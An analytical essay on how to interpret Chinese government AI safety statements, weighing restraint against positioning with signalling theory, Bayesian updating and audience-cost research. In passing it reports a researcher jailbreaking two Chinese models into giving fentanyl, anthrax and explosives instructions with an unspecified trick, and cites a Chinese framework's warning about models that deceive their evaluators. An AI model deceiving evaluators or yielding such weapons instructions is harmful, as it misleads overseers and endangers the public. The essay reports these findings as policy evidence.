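# Chinese official statements on AI safety: commitments or positioning?

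## The four statements and the dispute over how to read them

Since 2023 the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese government and the committees that write China's technical standards have steadily issued texts on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. In some, they instruct officials to build systems of supervision. In others, they tell foreign governments that AI must stay under human control, a point that Xi Jinping, who leads both Party and state, repeated on a visit to Washington in September 2026. People who study China disagree about how to interpret these texts. The texts may show that China is willing to accept restraint, meaning that it would give up some AI capability, speed, revenue or advantage for safety. They may also be positioning, meaning statements a government makes to gain reputation, allies or bargaining power, whatever it intends to do.

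American policy depends partly on the answer. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, renewed their calls for Washington to coordinate a slowdown with Beijing. The usual reply, according to the journalist Derek Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), is that America cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson added that many people who make this argument to him first say they are not China experts.

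### Which Chinese bodies can bind a company

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party directs the state. The Party's top bodies are the Central Committee, with about 200 full members, and the much smaller Politburo, which leads between the Committee's full meetings, or plenums. On the state side, the National People's Congress is the legislature, and the State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, is the cabinet that oversees the ministries.

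In China, state bodies create legal duties. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Congress and its Standing Committee make laws. State Council regulations rank below laws, and ministry rules rank below both. Article 91 bars a ministry from adding to anyone's obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds. Party decisions are not among these legal forms. But Article 3 places all legislation under the Party's leadership, so Party decisions direct what lawmakers and ministries write next. A company cannot be fined for ignoring a Party decision, though it can be fined for breaking a rule that a regulator later issues to carry it out.

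The two bodies that matter most for AI fit this scheme awkwardly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is a Party organ that also regulates companies, overseeing content rules, algorithm filings and security assessments. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC's guidance and has no lawmaking power, but its documents can gain force when a regulator uses them. *AI Safety in China* (2025), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes how this happens. Rules of July 2023 require developers of publicly available chatbots and image generators to register with the government. Before registration, the model must pass a test drawn from a bank of questions about risks listed in a TC260 technical document. Regulators also get access to the model before release, and both the provincial and the national office must approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems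 had registered.

### The four statements

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is the oldest of the four statements. Xi unveiled it in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme, and the Foreign Ministry published the text. It is addressed to other governments and is not binding on anyone, including China.

The Central Committee adopted the second text, a long reform document (the Decision), at its Third Plenum of 15–18 July 2024. One clause calls for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The Decision is written for the officials who must carry it out. It has high political authority for them, but it creates no duty that a court could enforce against a developer.

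In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures the leadership and Xi then sets out his position, which state media summarise for the rest of the party and government. The summary guides officials as the Decision does, and has no more legal force.

The AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework) lists risks and countermeasures. TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, saying that it implemented the Initiative. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a bulletin from SESEC, Europe's standards expert in China. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the release of version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington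 think tank, concludes that the Framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The official English translations of both versions then available suggest a foreign audience, but the CAC launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. The Framework is not binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the transcript of a television interview.

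### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

All four texts use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, and translators differ on which to use. TC260 used "security" in the English title of one of its documents, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* because it judged that the document deals mostly with accidents rather than sabotage. The document names more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data, and the answers a model gives about China's political system. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, which covers a group of such standards, concluded that they reflect the leadership's worry about output that the Party finds objectionable.

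A Chinese call for AI safety may therefore concern censorship, protecting computer systems from attack, public order, or loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). Often it concerns several of these at once. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies as inherent *anquan* risks of AI. An American reader would call the first a safety problem and the second a trade dispute.

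The meaning of *anquan* also depends on who is writing. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, highlighted an essay published that month by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. Chen sorted AI risk into six categories, beginning with political security, by which he meant hostile forces using fabricated video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter data governance and more home-grown technology, but did not call for slower development. Xi's phrase "human control" is similarly ambiguous, and Lee asks whose control it means. *Anquan* does sometimes refer to runaway AI, as it clearly does in Framework 3.0's passage on deceptive models and in parts of version 2.0. Readers have to work out which meaning is intended from the harm the text describes.

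### Three things a state might restrain

A government can limit what AI says, how people deploy it, or how capable developers can make it. China's record on these three kinds of limits varies a great deal, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer a question about another.

China has the most experience with the first. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of its binding AI rules to date. Companies spend money and time complying with these rules, but the Party wants the censorship for its own sake, and developers can make a model far more capable while still preventing it from discussing the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Strict speech rules are therefore almost no evidence of whether Beijing would accept slower AI development.

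Deployment is a mixed case. Requiring labels on AI-generated images, or a filing before a chatbot opens to the public, barely changes the pace of development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits China with the world's most extensive AI regulations and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. That finding reflects well on the regulators, but it is also a reason not to count their work as restraint. The government would be exercising restraint if it kept a powerful model off the market, or out of power grids and hospitals, until its makers could show that they controlled it, because that would sacrifice revenue and speed. For now, the State Council is promoting deployment through its "AI+" programme, which aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

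Limits on capability would include a ceiling on the computing power used in training, a halt when a model reaches a dangerous ability, and a ban on letting AI systems design their successors. Only these limits and the stricter kind of deployment control are relevant to whether China would slow down if others did. There is little public evidence that China wants them. In the Euronews article *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Una Hajdari saw no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down. When Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on a slowdown.

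### The case that the statements show willingness

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a July 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the hopeful case. MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, presents Chinese statements as evidence of a "desire to coordinate" and says China has signalled willingness to engage since at least 2017. The speakers include Xi, Premier Li Qiang, a vice premier and the ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The memo also notes that China joined Western governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023, and that Xi agreed with President Biden a year later that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

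This reading is persuasive partly because a wide range of speakers have repeated the message over several years and to very different audiences. Beijing also has a plausible motive, since the Party insists on controlling everything and has little reason to welcome a machine it cannot control. Sheehan and Singer count among its fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. On this view, Beijing could want a deal out of self-interest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues along similar lines in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

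The memo is selective, however, and its entries are of unequal weight. Five of the twelve concern scholars or China's AI safety institute rather than the government. One of them records that the scientist Yi Zeng signed an open letter for a pause in large AI experiments, which shows his own view and not the government's. In October MIRI updated the memo to include Framework 3.0's warning that AI's self-improvement might outrun human control. It did not add that, on the day the Framework came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate about a slowdown as "fear-mongering", as ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported.

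### The case that they serve China's standing

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies the Party's language and media, told outsiders in late 2025 to "expect China first, not safety first". Colville's best evidence comes from Chinese documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan named a stronger international position as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. An expert commentary published with a recent version of the Framework said it would help to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare the ground for Chinese AI to expand abroad, which is close to an open statement of positioning.

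Colville also tested two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, and used a simple trick to get them to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before. The finding counts against treating dense regulation as proof of concern about catastrophe. But a handful of prompts tried on two models from 2025 reflects what companies and regulators were paying attention to then, and is weak evidence of what Xi would concede in a negotiation.

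A second sceptical argument is based on what Chinese diplomats ask for. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, argues that Beijing's campaign is largely self-serving and meant to help China catch up. Xi was targeting American export controls when he told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security in AI. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says in the same article that China wants foreign chips, talent and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". If so, talk of shared risk is a way to ask for access, and it has already won China allies. The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed up as founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

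Chinese commentators make a similar accusation against Americans. Experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. American companies also benefit from scepticism about Beijing. An article in The Wire China notes that they cite China's supposed lack of interest in regulation when they lobby against rules at home.

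Much of this evidence is compatible with both readings. A government can seek prestige from a warning that it also believes, and bureaucracies can have motives that fit neither reading. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly updates of the Framework partly as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy. The two sides disagree about what Beijing would do if safety conflicted with national advantage. Colville expects it to choose advantage, while MIRI's memo implies that it would cooperate if it received a serious offer. Washington has made no such offer, since Trump rejects a slowdown too, so nobody has seen how China would respond to one. A warmer Chinese statement would do little to settle the disagreement. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University concedes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that, from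 Washington's perspective, even a sincere safety pledge offers little reassurance if outsiders cannot verify it.

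## When a statement reveals intentions: costly signals, cheap talk and indices

Foreign observers reading a Chinese safety pledge have to guess at the intention behind it. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have a standard way of modelling this problem, which starts by assuming two kinds of state. A restrained state would give up some AI capability or speed for safety if its rivals did the same, while a racing state would press ahead whatever it had promised. An observer cannot tell them apart, and both want to be seen as restrained, because a rival that believes them may slow its own work, relax its export controls or offer a deal. Real governments fall somewhere in between and contain officials who favour each approach, but two kinds are enough to show which statements should change an observer's mind.

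### The condition for a revealing signal

Call the benefit of being believed B. A state will send a signal if the signal costs it no more than B. So a signal tells the two kinds apart only when:

cost to the restrained state ≤ B < cost to the racing state

Let B be 10, and let the signal be a halt to the state's largest training runs. Halting lowers a restrained state's payoff by 4, since it was going to be careful anyway, and a racing state's by 15, since it loses the lead it wanted. The restrained state halts because it gains 6 overall, while the racing state would lose 5 and so continues training. An observer who sees the halt can therefore conclude that the state is restrained.

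Suppose instead that the halt costs the racing state only 8. That state still gains 2 by halting, so both kinds of state halt and the observer learns nothing, even though the halt was costly. Spending money or annoying its own companies shows that a government is sincere only if an insincere government would have refused to do the same, though people often treat such sacrifices as proof by themselves. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing. A statement that costs both kinds of sender close to nothing is cheap talk.

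A signal can also require too great a sacrifice. If the restrained state would lose 12 by halting and the racing state would lose 15, neither will halt, and observers cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a government willing to accept a mutual slowdown might still refuse to go first, because it could fall behind a rival that did not slow down. China's failure to slow down unilaterally is therefore fairly weak evidence about what it would do in a deal.

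The observer can partly control B, the benefit a state gets from being seen as restrained. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising rival could keep up limited containment whatever the rival does, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending. In the example where the restrained state loses 4 by halting and the racing state loses 8, a benefit of 10 makes it worthwhile for the racing state to imitate the restrained one, while a benefit of 6 does not. Similarly, if Washington kept some of its chip export controls in place regardless of what Beijing said, Beijing would have less to gain from insincere statements. But if Washington reduced B below 4, the restrained state would have no reason to signal either.

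### Four ways to pay for a signal

The idea that a state can make itself believable by limiting its own options, or tying its hands, goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this method with sinking costs. A leader who ties hands makes a public commitment and is penalised by the audience only for breaking it, while a leader who sinks costs spends money at once, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this also raises the risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

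Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining these distinctions gives four mechanisms, and Quek named the two that Fearon had left out. A state incurs installment costs in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. It incurs reducible costs at once but can recover some of them by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters while threatening war will lose fewer people if it does fight. In 2023 CSET applied all four mechanisms to AI.

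| Mechanism | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | Public commitments to test models; votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Licensing and registration of algorithms; testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
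| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers part of the cost | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The table sorts measures by the type of cost to the state, but it does not show whether an insincere state would accept the same cost. A public commitment ties a government's hands only if somebody can and will punish it for breaking its word. Otherwise the commitment is cheap talk. Experiments that Yoder reviews suggest that publics punish leaders less for broken assurances than for empty threats. A registration scheme for algorithms imposes costs on companies and regulators, but a racing government that wanted the scheme for censorship would accept those costs too, so the scheme cannot distinguish it from a sincere government.

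Quek also tested how people respond to these costs. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about Country X, which threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the type of cost and told respondents that sending the threat cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. When the cost was sunk, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The small dip at 2 could be chance, but a modest cost clearly did not make the threat more believable. Reducible costs were the only type for which each increase raised the average rating, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

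The most useful finding for judging Chinese statements may be that 54% of participants in the sunk-cost experiment who read about a threat with no sunk cost found it credible. They were ordinary Americans judging a hypothetical threat, so the result may not apply to diplomats judging a promise. Still, if half an audience will believe cheap talk, any government has a reason to use it, whether or not it means what it says.

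### When free words still carry information

Cheap talk is sometimes informative. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Wolitzky, 2024) describes two extreme cases. If the speaker and listener want the same outcome, the speaker has no reason to lie, and the listener can learn everything the speaker knows. If the speaker wants the listener to take the same one of two actions whatever the truth is, the listener learns nothing, because the speaker would always say whatever produces that action.

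*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the speaker can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more informative the talk can be.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government's real worry about losing control of AI is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that foreign governments want to match their cooperation to it. The government always wants 0.1 more cooperation than its worry would justify. It cannot credibly report a worry of exactly 0.52, because it would gain by overstating it. But it can credibly say whether its worry is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", foreign governments assume 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", they assume 0.65. A government whose worry is exactly 0.3 wants cooperation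 of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Less worried governments therefore prefer to say "below" and more worried ones "above", so each tells the truth. If the government wants 0.25 or more extra cooperation, even this rough statement is no longer credible.

The credibility of a Chinese statement depends on its subject. An AI accident that spread across borders would hurt both China and the United States, and both gain if each can warn the other. A Chinese statement about wanting to exchange such warnings may therefore be believable even if it is cheap talk. A statement meant to persuade the United States to slow down is less credible, because a China that was racing ahead would want this at least as much as a China that was holding back.

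Cheap talk can also reveal priorities. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so praise for both goods is uninformative. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. In Yoder's diplomatic example, the United States made its commitment to Berlin more believable in the 1960s by acknowledging that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. Similarly, how a Chinese document ranks development, security and international standing may be more informative than its praise for any one of them. Yoder warns, however, that states trying to reassure others have reasons to misstate their priorities. A ranking written for foreigners therefore deserves less trust than one that officials have to use.

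All these models assume that the listener cannot check what the speaker says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, the speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. A government can move its statements toward that end by letting others inspect what it describes.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

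Much of the theory of signalling concerns threats, whereas a safety pledge is an attempt to reassure. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose work Yoder discusses, defines reassurance as signalling one's motives early enough to avoid a conflict of interest. States need reassurance because some would rather cooperate with a partner than exploit it, others would rather exploit it, and neither kind wants to be the only one cooperating. Kydd's solution is to build trust in stages. Two states might sign a trade treaty first and, if it holds, move on to a security treaty, where more is at stake.

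Yoder is less optimistic, for reasons that apply well to AI. A state that buys weapons to back up a threat can use them if it has to fight, but a state that gives up weapons to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable, including to third parties, even if it is sincere. The cost to the honest state rises towards B, and honest states stop signalling.

Rising powers have a further difficulty in showing good intentions, because stronger states can punish them for misbehaving while they are weak. A hostile rising power therefore has good reason to cooperate until it is stronger. Yoder uses China as the example. In the early 2000s, China worked within American-led institutions and had done little to overturn them, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment while its economy grew. China's cooperation could not reassure them, so Washington hedged.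 By this reasoning, a well-meaning rising state can do almost nothing to prove its good intentions without making a sacrifice.

A receiver may also misjudge which issue a signal is about. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, military power or control over shipping, and only some of these threaten the United States directly. Yoder argues that a state trying to reassure others will attribute its hostile acts to a harmless motive. With AI, a state is similarly tempted to attribute its cooperative acts to a reassuring motive. Because *anquan* has many meanings, a foreign reader may take a rule made to protect the Party as evidence of concern about runaway AI, and Beijing has little reason to correct the mistake.

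### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes between signals and indices as evidence of a state's intentions. A signal means whatever the two sides have come to understand by it, so a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is evidence other than what the state tells the observer, which the observer believes is tied to the state's capabilities or intentions.

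During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Quek describes this as one of the key pieces of intelligence that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Quek classifies the order under reducible costs, since prepared hospitals would have made a war less deadly for the United States. The order also worked much like an index, because it went to people who had to act on it and Moscow learned of it through its own spies.

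Orders to a government's own officials are good evidence of its intentions because some officials will carry them out even if the leadership is insincere. If the Politburo told the ministries to build an AI oversight system, they would write rules, hire inspectors and delay products, all of which would burden a state racing to develop AI. The leadership could quietly tell officials to ignore the order, but many people would then know it was insincere. A speech at the United Nations gives nobody in China work to do, so an insincere one would put almost no burden on the state.

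An order to officials is weaker evidence of intentions once it is public. Chinese leaders know that foreigners read published Party documents, and a government that knows which evidence its rivals trust can start to produce it. A published order is therefore partly an index and partly a signal. Budgets, staffing and confidential instructions are better indices, because they are expensive to stage or were not meant for foreigners to see. Vague orders are also weak indices, because officials can comply by doing very little.

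Observers can also mistake a company's decision for a state's. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Chinese military researchers have already confused an American company with the state, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). They treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the world's best players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

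### How far one piece of evidence should move an observer

Few signals separate the two kinds of state perfectly. Usually either kind might send the signal, so the observer has to adjust their estimate of how likely each kind is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the adjustment. All the numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates about China.

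An observer might start with a 30% belief that a state is restrained, expecting 30 of 100 such states to be restrained and 70 to be racing. If 90% of restrained states and 60% of racing states would give a speech calling for AI to stay under human control, then 27 restrained states and 42 racing states would give it. Hearing the speech would therefore raise the observer's belief that the state is restrained from 30% to about 39% (27 of 69).

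Now suppose that 50% of restrained states and 10% of racing states would adopt a binding rule that limits training. That makes 15 restrained and 7 racing states, so the probability that a state adopting the rule is restrained is 15 out of 22, or about 0.68. Fewer restrained states would adopt the rule than give the speech, but the rule is far stronger evidence because restrained states are 5 times as likely as racing states to adopt it and only 1.5 times as likely to give the speech. If both kinds of state were equally likely to do something, seeing a state do it should not change the observer's estimate.

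Only 3 restrained states would fail to give the speech, compared with 28 racing ones, so the probability that a silent state is restrained would drop to about 0.10. Because almost every state gives the speech, it is informative mainly when it is missing. The absence of a binding rule lowers the probability less, to about 0.19, because half of the restrained states would not have adopted one either.

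Treating five such speeches as independent evidence would overcount them, raising the belief from 0.30 to about 0.76, more than the binding rule does. Officials in a one-party state have to repeat the leader's line, whatever the leader intends. Once Xi has said something, a minister is almost certain to repeat it under either hypothesis, so the repetition adds almost no evidence. A new speaker adds evidence mainly by saying something the line did not require. This weakens MIRI's memo, which relies partly on the number of Chinese speakers it lists.

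Starting beliefs also matter a great deal. Someone who begins at 0.60 and hears only the speech ends at about 0.69. Someone who begins at 0.10 and sees the binding rule ends at about 0.36. Two careful readers can therefore agree about the strength of every piece of evidence and still disagree about Beijing. Their disagreement would then be about China's past conduct, which is what a starting belief should be based on.

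### When power and intentions change later

In the model so far, a state's intentions and circumstances stay fixed. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, drop that assumption. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that, if it gained overwhelmingly powerful AI, it would not use it to destroy them as independent states. They use "restraint" to mean this promise about how a state would use AI, not a promise to give up AI capability. They identify two difficulties.

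The power-shift problem is that today's behaviour and penalties may not carry over once AI has made one state much stronger. For example, a penalty of 15 deters a state that would gain 10 by breaking its word, but not if AI raises that gain to 40. The penalty may also shrink, since a dominant state needs other countries' goodwill less.

In Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Both bear the same sunk cost, but the aggressive state gains more from being believed because it will then exploit its advantage. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to the restrained state and 20 to the aggressive one. A cost must exceed 20 to deter the aggressive state, but any cost above 10 already deters the restrained one.

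Tying hands can make a pledge reliable without revealing any goodwill. If the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, states with good and bad intentions alike will make the promise and keep it. An observer can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state made it. Washington and Beijing distrust each other, so this is the kind of assurance they might realistically hope for from each other.

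The type-shift problem is that the state itself may change. New leaders come in, and the old ones may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest give a threshold for when a rival would attack first. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, V the rival's loss if it does, and c the rival's loss from fighting a preventive war now. The rival holds off only while p is no greater than c/V. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 20 and V is 100. The rival then attacks if the chance of reversal is above 20%, even if the state's promise was sincere.

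Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would apply to other countries, but the threshold is easy to apply to a slowdown. For an American government deciding whether to slow down alongside China, c is what it loses by continuing to race, including through the accidents that racing makes more likely, and V is what it loses if China secretly resumes racing and overtakes it. Slowing down makes sense only if the chance that China secretly resumes is below c/V.

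Patell and Guest's most pessimistic results apply less well, because they assume that one side is certain to win an overwhelming advantage. If a country catches its partner cheating on a slowdown early enough, it can start racing again. Quick detection therefore makes V smaller, and a fairly doubtful promise becomes acceptable. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be easier when rivals are unsure who will get ahead, and note that it may only need to last until the strategic situation changes.

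The power-shift problem does apply to China's current statements. A country that is behind gives up less by proposing that everyone slow down, and gains more if the country ahead agrees. So Beijing's statements while American companies have the strongest models are a poor guide to what it would do if it led. The type-shift problem applies too. Xi has led China since 2012, so Beijing's leadership changes less often than Washington's, but no election or independent court would constrain him if he changed his mind. Old assurances therefore deserve less weight than recent ones. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic statements as noisy evidence with some value, and think continuing contact helps because it refreshes that evidence.

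### Six questions to ask of a statement

An outsider can ask the same six questions about any Chinese statement on AI safety. The question about cost matters most because it applies the separating condition directly. The others help to estimate that cost or establish whether the state ever incurred it. The answers cannot be added into a score, because an author's high rank does not make up for a pledge that a racing state would readily sign.

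- Issuer's rank. Can the body that issued the statement give orders to the people who would have to act on it? The Politburo can, and a standards committee cannot.
- Intended reader. Did the authors write for Chinese officials, Chinese companies or foreign governments? Instructions to officials deserve more weight than speeches to foreigners, and somewhat less once the authors expect foreigners to read them.
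- Specificity. Does the text name a limit, a deadline or a responsible office? Precise wording does not make a cheap promise sincere, but it lets others recognise a breach.
- Cost to an insincere state. What would a racing China lose by making this statement, or by keeping to it? If it would lose nothing, or would want the same measure for censorship or industrial policy, the statement reveals little about restraint.
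- Outside checkability. Could a foreign government or independent researcher find out whether China had done what it said, without relying on Beijing's word?
- Follow-through. What did officials do afterwards that they would not have done anyway? Relevant evidence includes binding rules, budgets, inspections and products that regulators kept off the market.

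## Who could punish Beijing for a broken promise

A public pledge constrains Beijing only if somebody would punish it for a breach. Xi faces no competitive election, but the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that leaders in that position can still have reason to fear punishment at home, which many scholars had assumed was unlikely. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) summarises her three conditions for audience costs, the penalties that audiences impose for broken commitments. A country can meet all three without holding elections: people at home must have some way to punish the leader, they must think worse of a leader who backs down, and outsiders must be able to see this.

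### The Chinese public

Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. In the first two rounds, 3,261 people read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that China stayed out, and others that China threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval of the government was 12 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat. The difference was 16 points in the American experiment that Li and Chen were copying.

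Their third round is more relevant to a safety pledge because it tested a promise to cooperate. They asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Compared with a China that never offered to take part, disapproval was 7 points higher if China promised troops and sent none, and 10 points higher if it sent them and withdrew midway. Of the disapproving respondents who gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned damage to China's international reputation.

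So Chinese citizens do seem to dislike broken promises, including broken promises to cooperate. But the respondents came from an online panel that was younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and the survey gave them a clear account of what China had promised and what it then did. Outside a survey, citizens would first have to learn that a promise had been broken.

Other experiments in China suggest that leaders have ways to avoid the penalty. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) surveyed people about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. If promises work the same way, Beijing would risk very little public disapproval by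 breaking a pledge to keep AI "under human control", and more by breaking a numerical limit on training.

Leaders can also choose how to explain a retreat. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) reports a 2015 experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of a leader who made concessions rose if the leader accepted UN mediation, invoked China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to development, or pledged economic sanctions in place of force. It fell only if the leader gave way to American military threats, most of all among nationalists and hawks. Chinese leaders could probably defend an AI slowdown at home more easily as part of a UN plan than as a concession to an American demand.

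Keeping the promise could sometimes draw more disapproval at home than breaking it. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022) that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then don't act tough. A government that had spent years denouncing American chip controls might look weak if it honoured a deal with Washington.

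Most of this research is about leaders who do less than they threatened, whereas a state breaks a promise of restraint by doing more than it said it would. The best test of that difference is *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2014), in which Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked 2,226 Americans to judge a president's handling of a foreign invasion.

| What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president had kept the commitment's outcome consistent |
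|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 51% (promised to stay out and did) |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 53% (threatened force and used it) |

The right-hand column shows how respondents judged a president who took the same action after announcing it. By comparison, breaking a promise to stay out lowered approval by 12 points, and breaking a threat lowered it by 22. When the president cited new information and the agreement of military experts, approval of the broken promise rose to 51%, and the penalty nearly disappeared. The 12-point penalty itself may not be reliable, since Takei and Paolino failed to reproduce it in 2023. If Beijing abandoned a slowdown, it could offer a similar excuse by announcing that an American company had secretly trained a stronger model.

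A promise about AI training is even harder for the public to enforce. Citizens can see whether troops have left for a peacekeeping mission, but not what a data centre is computing. If they learned of the breach because a Chinese company released the world's best model, many might feel proud. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their country gained from it, and there is no obvious reason to think Chinese citizens would be more likely to do so.

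### What censorship does to a pledge

Censorship seems to weaken the public's ability to punish Beijing further. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, found that a free press and rules for appointing or removing leaders are important determinants of audience costs, and China lacks a free press. Li and Chen cite research from 2013 finding that Chinese censors tolerated criticism of leaders but not posts that could set off collective action. Under that approach, people could complain about a broken promise but could not use posts to organise over it.

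A good reply to this is that an authoritarian government's decision to allow or stifle protests is informative, because both the protests and their repression can hurt the government. Weiss (2013) made this argument in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, extends it to reassurance, using China's 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal. Public anger drew foreigners' attention to China's threats, while seeing the state manage that anger assured them that the threats were conditional.

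The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. A government that allows a free press can't keep its pledges from the public. Beijing can confine a pledge to foreign audiences, so if it promotes one at home, it has accepted a risk it could have avoided.

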